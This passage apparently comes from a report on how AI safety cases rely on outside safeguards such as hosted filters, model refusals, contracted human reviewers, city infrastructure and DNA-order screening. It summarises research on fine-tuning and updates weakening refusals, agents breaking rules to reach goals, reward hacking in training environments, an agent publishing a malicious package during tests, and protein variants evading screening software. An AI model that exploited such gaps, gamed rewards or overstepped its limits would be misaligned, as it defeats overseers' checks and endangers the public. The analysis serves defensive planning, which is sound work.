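The filters may also be less reliable in some languages. Microsoft trained and tested its four main text classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages but that "the quality might vary", and it tells customers to do their own testing. Microsoft gives no error rates with that warning, so a firm with customers in Poland or Indonesia has no figure to put in its safety case.

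Derner and Batistič found that attacks succeeded substantially more often when harmful text appeared inside an image in a less widely used language (cited in Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*). Their finding concerns models' refusals, not hosted filters. A firm can't avoid such attacks by selling only in English-speaking countries, because an attacker can choose the language.

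### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. The company says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen and it wants to work on other problems. It is not offering help with migration. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

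A closure announced months ahead is easier to plan for than a silent change, if the notice reaches the people who need it. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion thread about a plugin that connects online forums to the service, one forum operator wrote that they noticed the closure while disabling the plugin. An operator who leaves the plugin running might not learn of the closure until January, when the scores stop coming. The handling of comments would then depend on how a programmer decided, possibly years ago, to deal with a missing score.

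A site that switches from Perspective to another service has to choose its threshold again, because a score of 0.7 from Perspective doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from a competitor. Ideally, the site does this by running both services on the same comments while Perspective still works, since nobody can get new scores from it afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text for researchers to use as a comparison.

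### The model's own refusals

Yoshioka (2025) reported on Microsoft's message board that a model on Azure kept refusing requests after Yoshioka switched off the content filters. An external staff moderator from Accenture, a consulting firm, replied that the refusals probably came from the model itself. The filter and the model's training are separate safeguards, and different companies often maintain them. On Azure, Microsoft runs the filter and a developer such as OpenAI trains the model.

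A deployer that only checks whether harmful answers get through can't tell whether the model's refusals or the host's filter is stopping them. If an update weakens the refusals, the filter may still block the worst answers and hide the change, much as the Therac-20's protective circuits hid its software bug. The deployer would then discover the weakness only when the filter failed. On Azure, which marks filter blocks, the deployer can avoid this by counting them separately from refusals.

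### Fine-tuning

Deployers often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples to make it better at a particular job. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless, and newer papers treat the effect as established. Here the deployer itself damages the safeguard, usually without meaning to, and the developer's published safety results no longer describe the model in use.

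Researchers usually start with a model that refuses nearly everything on a list of harmful requests, fine-tune it on ordinary data, and then test it on the same list again. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, as judged by another model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for example, the rate is close to zero before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data contain neither harmful content nor refusals.

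The largest reported drop in refusals comes from models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models, four harmless datasets and two safety tests. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the models complied with from under 10% to as much as 87.12%. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the harmless recordings closest to harmful ones. A deployer using its own customer-service calls would probably see less damage, but it could not easily tell how close its recordings were to harmful ones.

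*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models, from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, lost a substantial part of their safety after fine-tuning on a standard set of school maths word problems, though less than models fine-tuned on harmful data. The paper's method, also called RefusalGuard, preserved much more of that safety, but it can reduce a model's ability. After a third model was fine-tuned on harmful data, its accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with the standard method.

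Some deployers fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. A support team might, for example, collect annoying refusals and train the model to stop making them. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a similar process. The researchers wrote harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, trained it to answer them, and studied when it also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

The damage may be shallower than these figures suggest. After fine-tuning, the audio models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism connecting what the model recognises to what it writes, and that this is why refusals are both easy to lose and possible to restore. However, a deployer has to notice that refusals have been lost before it can restore them.

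### New versions

A deployer's model will change even if the deployer never fine-tunes it, because hosts replace old versions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, reports that the Gemini service it used changed twice while the test was being designed. The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved noticeably differently. The newest was much safer, with persuasion attempts down by about 50 percentage points on topics such as committing physical violence.

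Other updates have had the opposite effect. Ford and colleagues gave the same 726 prompts, written by 26 professional attackers, to four models and later to their successors. People rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, as a range across text-only prompts and prompts with images.

| Developer | Older model | Harmful answers | Newer model | Harmful answers |
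|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 4–7% | GPT-5 | 26–27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | under 3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 63–72% | Pixtral Large | 50–60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 32–36% | Qwen Omni | 34–35% |

In their summary, Ford and colleagues give increases of only 8% for the GPT models and 10% for Claude, which don't match the rates they report for each model. The two rounds also used different panels of raters. Both sets of figures show an increase for GPT and Claude, so the direction seems fairly secure. All eight models are now old, so the table is more useful as a warning about upgrades than as a guide to current products.

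This is at least partly because developers want fewer refusals. The newer GPT and Claude models flatly refused much less often than the older ones. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's 2.0 models as substantially safer than the 1.5 models but too ready to refuse harmless requests, which Google set out to correct in version 2.5. Some automated safety scores then got worse, but Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged the losses overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not egregious. That may be right for Google's purposes. A deployer with a children's app might find some of the same answers unacceptable, but it doesn't get to make that decision.

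Results for agents are similarly mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent might break rules to reach its goal. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. The paper emphasizes the increases for Grok and GPT most, but with only 40 scenarios, several of the differences between old and new models could be due to chance.

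A model's behaviour can also change without a new version name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially within a few months. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that checks for such changes every two weeks. It asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics and records when they refuse. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model. But GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

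The models had begun refusing encyclopedia text, so the changes made them more restrictive rather than more dangerous. Dai and colleagues could not see what had caused the changes. A relying party could use their method with harmful requests in place of the passages, and it would detect a loss of refusals equally well.

### Compression

Hosts save money by running models in compressed form. The usual method is quantization, which stores each of a model's internal numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model needs less memory and often performs nearly as well on ordinary tasks.

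Compression's effect on refusals is hard to predict. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier findings that compression generally makes models less safe but sometimes makes them refuse more, and that moderate 4-bit compression can preserve or even improve trustworthiness. More severe compression looks worse. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), a model compressed to 3 bits gave biased answers on between 6% and 21% of the test items where it had previously shown no social bias. Standard quality measures didn't reveal the change. The study measured bias, so it doesn't establish that refusals fail in the same way. But a host that checks only general quality before switching to a compressed model could miss either problem.

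Context compression converts material that a model reads, such as a long uploaded document, into a shorter internal form. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests arrived in this form. Compression had moved the requests away from the pattern of internal activity that normally triggers a refusal, and adding that pattern back restored refusals. A company that adds a document-upload feature may see compression as a way to cut costs and not think to repeat its safety tests.

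### Is it still the same model?

A deployer may also want to check that the host is serving the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published model. Test results for the published model may not apply to a service that deviates from it, even if the cause is quantization rather than fraud.

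The same model gives different answers to the same question, so auditors checking whether a host is running the advertised model collect many answers and compare their statistics. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A harmless change, such as a new randomness setting, shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stay unusual. On 26 honest services, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups.

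Substituting only some of the answers is an obvious way to save money without getting caught. Suppose a host sends a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model, and each substituted answer gives itself away with probability q. The chance that m requests all look normal is about e^(−εqm). To keep that chance below δ, an auditor needs roughly

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests, the formula in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). If the host substitutes 10% of answers, one in five of those is recognisable, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing the substitution, m is about 150. Honest answers sometimes look suspicious too, so a real audit needs more. The same paper reports that auditors can sometimes detect a 4-bit version of a model, depending on the model and the questions they ask.

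False accusations are a serious problem for all these tests. A host may add its own system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before every request), and this alone can make it look as if an honest host has substituted a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid this by recording which tools a model chooses in a set of situations instead of what it writes, and its test correctly distinguished the models in all 630 pairs. *CertClaim* (2026) argues that most existing tests compare a service with the advertised model in a single configuration, so an honest host that changes its deployment can still fail. A failed test is a reason to ask the host what changed, and the deployer should repeat its safety tests whatever the answer.

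Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* that the host supply cryptographic evidence, for a small, selected share of requests, that it ran the promised model. Doing so slows the service by less than 1%. The deployer no longer has to infer the model's identity from its answers, but the host has to agree to take part. The evidence would also cover only the model, so a host could pass every check even if its content filter had stopped working.

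## Human reviewers employed by another organisation

If a content filter stops working, human reviewers might still notice what it lets through, and many deployers rely on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. But the reviewers may work for a contractor, and the filter may determine which content they see.

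### From a flag to a decision

The data-analysis firm's review contractor uses software that scans the agent's logs and queues the suspicious ones. A reviewer opens the next item, reads an extract, then dismisses the item, refers it to the firm or halts the job.

Reviewers who see only flagged logs can't find an attack that the software missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In one version, staff review only the cases that an AI system flags. In the other, they also review some unflagged cases. When the AI flags 60% of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target in the first version and 25 in the second. When it flags all the errors it can detect, 21 and 27 do. Reviewing some unflagged cases alongside the weaker AI's flags therefore worked better than relying on the stronger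 AI's flags alone, because even the stronger AI can't detect some kinds of error. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about which errors those are.

The reviewer also depends on what the contractor's screen shows. A log extract may leave out the customer's original request, and without it the reviewer may not be able to tell whether a probe of another company's server is an attack or a security test which that company ordered.

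Being able to halt a job is of little use once it has finished. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Irregular's tests was online for about an hour, so a reviewer who read the log that evening could not have prevented the downloads. Anthropic has since built a monitor for its own tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so preventing harm no longer depends on how quickly the human responds.

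The decision then has to reach someone at the firm who can act on it. If the contractor closes 300 flags as harmless and sends only a monthly total, the firm cannot spot a bad decision. Contacts also go out of date. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), a Meta employee described repeatedly trying to reach particular teams about a problem and discovering that they no longer existed.

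### When flags outnumber reviewers

Suppose the contractor assigns the firm 10 reviewers, who each clear 30 items an hour for 7 hours a day, or 2,100 items a day in total. The contract requires same-day review, and the contractor provides it while about 2,000 flags arrive each day. Then the firm gains customers, or somebody makes the flagging software slightly more sensitive, and flags rise to 2,600 a day. The backlog grows by 500 items a day. After two working weeks, 5,000 items are waiting, and a new flag waits more than two days for a reviewer. Nobody has changed the procedure, and the safety case still cites same-day review. If the agent's jobs continue while their flags wait, the queue has failed open.

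The contractor could hire three more reviewers. It could also press the existing ones to work faster, cutting their time per item from two minutes to about 97 seconds, or raise the threshold for flagging so that fewer items arrive. Only hiring preserves the safeguard the firm paid for, and it costs the contractor the most. Faster review is particularly hard for the firm to detect, because the queue stays empty and the contractor still keeps its same-day promise.

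A small change in the AI system can substantially increase the amount of human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment on two systems whose accuracy, when they worked alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A deployer that switched from the second system to the first would need about a third more review, and would have little warning of this from comparing their accuracy. Demand for human help can also jump within minutes, for example if many driverless cars need help from remote staff at once during a power cut.

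Anthropic, which used its own reviewers, ran short of review capacity. Its models train on environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards, and they can earn some of these rewards by cheating. Software flagged suspect environments, but a human had to judge each one. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

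### Rare cases and dismissed flags

Even with enough staff, people are worse at spotting things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studies people sorting images of white blood cells, explains that when abnormal cells are rare, people answer "normal" more often and miss more of the abnormal ones. Reviewers who see a similar mix of cases can develop the same bias, so a second reviewer may miss the same cases as the first and deserves less credit than an independent check would.

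Attacks on real targets were rare enough in Irregular's tests that a reviewer could have worked for weeks without seeing one and come to expect every flag to be a false alarm.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models reviewed drafts containing errors, so its results are only suggestive about human reviewers. When the researchers told the models that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The models were able to find the errors, since they corrected an error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. If people behave similarly, a firm that tells its contractor the agent is very reliable may get less careful reviews.

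Anthropic reported in August that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. It did not say how many environments were affected. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. The reviewers were Anthropic's own, so this is evidence about review in general, not outsourcing. A contractor's staff would usually know less about the system they were reviewing and find it harder to consult its designers.

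### Experiments on people checking AI

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real products may be wrong less often, in which case radiologists would see fewer bad suggestions but might trust each one more.

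A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals also found that people were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which cites that study, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The AI's explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

Reviewers may also be confident when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, which are faults that cause no obvious failure. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A contractor's report that its reviewers were confident is therefore weak evidence that their decisions were right.

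In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so the errors they missed did limited damage. In a review queue where the AI's judgement stands unless a reviewer overrules it, every missed error would go through.

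At those rates, if 1% of the 2,100 items the firm's contractor reviews each day were real problems, its reviewers would catch about 9 of the 21 and raise about 208 false alarms. Only 4% of their objections would be right, and whoever received them at the firm might soon stop taking them seriously.

People also miss errors in other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which researchers gave scientific peer reviewers papers with known flaws. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training improved this only modestly. So part of the problem is that checking is difficult, and removing people's deference to AI would not solve it.

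Most of these experiments used artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes this criticism of the field generally, arguing that researchers know too little about how people oversee AI in their jobs. A relying party shouldn't use the 44% figure in its safety case, but assuming that reviewers catch nearly everything would be just as hard to justify.

### Staff cuts

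Social media companies have outsourced human review for years, and some of them are now cutting it back. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors as it introduced more advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of those vendors. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year.

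Telus, a Canadian company, had already closed a large operation in Barcelona, where it had moderated posts for Meta since 2018 in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. It laid off 2,062 people there in 2025 after Meta ended the contract, as The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports. A union is suing both companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had taken legal action over pay and psychological harm. The companies say the reasons were economic.

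*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a similar change at TikTok. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers while TikTok and Meta moved some of the work elsewhere.

*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November Guardian report in which a Meta employee described "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds. If the contractor with 10 reviewers lost half of them, the effect on the queue would be the same as if the number of flags doubled.

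Staff cuts don't prove that moderation got worse. Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees complained that the AI handles nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English. Both claims could be true, since Meta's figures are averages and a system can improve overall while getting worse in Catalan. A safety case that describes trained people reviewing flagged items is out of date once software does the reviewing, even if the software is better. Meta knew about the change because it made the decision itself, but a deployer whose contractor makes the same change may not hear about it unless the contract requires notice.

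### The Uber test vehicle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car also had a safeguard from another company, but Uber had arranged not to use it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

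Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time the label changed. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in. The system alerted the operator only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

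According to records, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

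Uber had also weakened the human safeguard. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. Uber had reason to expect a problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

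The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. It noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation and get worse as the automation fails less often. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Telling her to pay attention was unlikely to be enough, and Uber had removed most of the safeguards that might have saved the pedestrian if her attention lapsed.

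Uber fixed the technical conflict with Volvo's brakes before it resumed testing that December. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on.

### Time, authority and planted cases

Many of these failures arguably come from running human review badly, and reviewers with enough time do catch a lot. *For the record*, a survey of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, the firm's 10 reviewers would clear about 930 items a day instead of 2,100. Clinicians checking notes of their own appointments would also know what the patient had said, whereas a contractor's reviewer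 has only the log. Even so, omissions were particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

Reviewers also need the authority to block work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tests AI research pipelines over 280 runs, including a version in which a human can refuse to approve a flawed study. According to its subtitle, human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. The paper counts a refusal over a design flaw as a success, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid publishing bad results. But a reviewer who refused everything would also avoid that, so a firm that judges its contractor this way should also count the good work the contractor blocks.

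Planted test cases give reviewers something to find and let the relying party measure how often they catch bad cases. They may also counter the prevalence effect. The blood-cell experiment varies how many abnormal cells appear among the items with known answers, while keeping the real stream the same, to see whether people's judgements shift. If they do, a contractor could make reviewers more alert by planting more bad cases, though this would probably also lead to more false alarms.

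After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera to monitor the driver's attention directly. The camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. A contractor could similarly record how long reviewers spend on each item, which would reveal the drop from two minutes to 97 seconds even while the queue stayed empty.

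Planted cases can overstate how well reviewers perform, because an invented error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Counting the Bandages* planned to compare the two, but the model that wrote its drafts made no natural errors in 140 attempts. Until someone has made that comparison for a contractor's own work, the firm should treat a catch rate from planted cases as an optimistic estimate.

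## Public infrastructure and screening services as safeguards

Some safety arguments depend on organisations that have no contract with the AI company, such as a city that runs traffic lights or a laboratory supplier that refuses suspicious orders. These organisations have their own budgets and priorities. Unlike a review contractor, they may not know that an AI company relies on them, and they have no particular reason to warn it when something changes.

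### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

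Waymo had planned for traffic lights going dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer. The worker gives advice but does not take over the driving.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and for the first few hours they had little trouble. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon, but that the cars' requests for confirmation did not rise far above their usual level until about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

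The requests rose together because they had the same cause. On an ordinary day, roadworks might confuse one car and a double-parked lorry another, but at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars needs a minute of help once an hour. That keeps about 13 remote workers busy on average. If dark signals make every car need that help five times an hour, the company needs about 67 workers at once. With fewer, the queue grows for as long as the lights stay off. These figures are invented, but any company that staffs its remote centre for scattered problems faces the same risk.

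It is less clear why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the difficulty came from the blackout's scale as it persisted into the evening and the cars' caution at fully dark signals. The Voice of San Francisco adds that the cars met more dark intersections as the evening went on. The sun also set at about 5 p.m. that day, and an unlit signal is harder to see at night, though Waymo has not given this as a reason.

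Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. They depended on only a few of the city's traffic signals failing at a time, and this assumption mattered more as the fleet grew. On the day of the December 2025 outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

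The check failed closed, meaning that a car that got no answer stayed where it was. Staying put is usually the cautious choice for a single car, but a car stopped in an intersection is an obstacle, and some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

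### The emergency hotline

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, or almost two per car. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says that dark signals did not cause all of these stops, because the regulator's definition also includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic.

Some of the stopped cars got in the way of public transit and emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo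 on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo fully blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a burning building.

Waymo runs a hotline for such emergencies. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to a summary by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. So the cars' remote help and the city's means of reporting a stuck car failed for the same reason, although they would appear to be two separate safeguards.

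As a last resort, firefighters or police officers could move a car themselves. They had less time than usual for this because power cuts strand people in lifts and set off building alarms. Emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. At the substation where the outage started, the first crew to arrive found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other fire engines.

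The city and the company disagree about how often this happened. At a hearing in January, Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car. The city documented at least four cases of driverless cars being moved and thinks it missed more, since its staff put their main duties ahead of paperwork. It also concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Neither count is reliable enough to put in a safety case, but the ambulance's delay and the time on hold are well documented.

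Six months earlier, during another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. According to the city, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that in December the mayor telephoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road, and the company complied. Relying on a mayor to intervene personally would be a poor safeguard in an earthquake.

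### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, so its staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain told supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dead signals.

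This change should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check in the conditions Waymo designed it for. Whether that makes the cars more dangerous depends on how often remote workers used to tell a car not to go. If they almost never did, the checks added delay and very little safety. Waymo has said that its cars recognise dead signals confidently in most contexts, and the thousands of successful crossings support this, but in explaining the change it did not say how often remote workers disagreed with the car.

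The fix is also specific to traffic lights. Waymo attributes the December delays to a backlog of requests, but an earthquake could also cut the connections between the cars and the remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

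San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. It wants companies to consult local agencies on these plans and test them in joint exercises. It also asked for the time, place and length of each stop, which Waymo has treated as confidential. Waymo released the totals voluntarily but told the regulator that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. The city has the better argument, because its fire department can't plan around stationary cars without knowing where they tend to stop, and the June and December emergencies showed that it could not count on getting through by telephone.

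### Screening of DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA made to order. The companies that make it can compare each order with genetic sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse to ship. An AI developer can therefore argue that harmful advice from its model is not enough to cause a biological attack, because the attacker would still have to obtain the material, and a supplier might well refuse the order.

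Developers' documents refer to this obstacle in different ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a test of whether the model could help somebody get past DNA screening. If the model does poorly, that is evidence that it would not defeat the screening, but not that the screening works or that every supplier uses it. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI wrote that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier but not an absolute one. This statement is more careful, but it does not estimate how much protection the barrier provides.

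Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found a serious gap in DNA screening software. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*), their Microsoft-led team used AI design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. They ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs of the kind that DNA suppliers use. The programs recognised the original proteins well but did not reliably recognise the altered ones, and some did much worse than others.

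The researchers told the software's makers before publishing and worked with them on repairs. The repaired programs caught an average of about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to still work. The team used computer predictions to judge which versions would work and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful. Because the 97% is an average across programs, an individual program may catch fewer, and a supplier benefits only if it installs the repair.

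This was an unrevealed failure until the researchers looked. A developer that cited DNA screening in 2023 would have been relying on software with a gap that neither it nor the software's makers knew about. Progress in AI created the gap, so a developer can't assume that screening will remain equally strong as AI improves. But the study used specialised protein-design tools, not chatbots, and it doesn't show that a general-purpose model could help someone without training exploit the gap.

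Screening software helps only if suppliers act on its warnings. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, it had ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. The buyer was a genuine research organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers. Even so, a safety case that assumed a typical supplier would refuse the order would have been badly wrong in this test.

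### Who has to screen

Most gene synthesis screening began voluntarily. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to check both orders and customers. A supplier outside the consortium can avoid the cost of these checks and charge less, which gives companies that do screen a reason to want a legal requirement.

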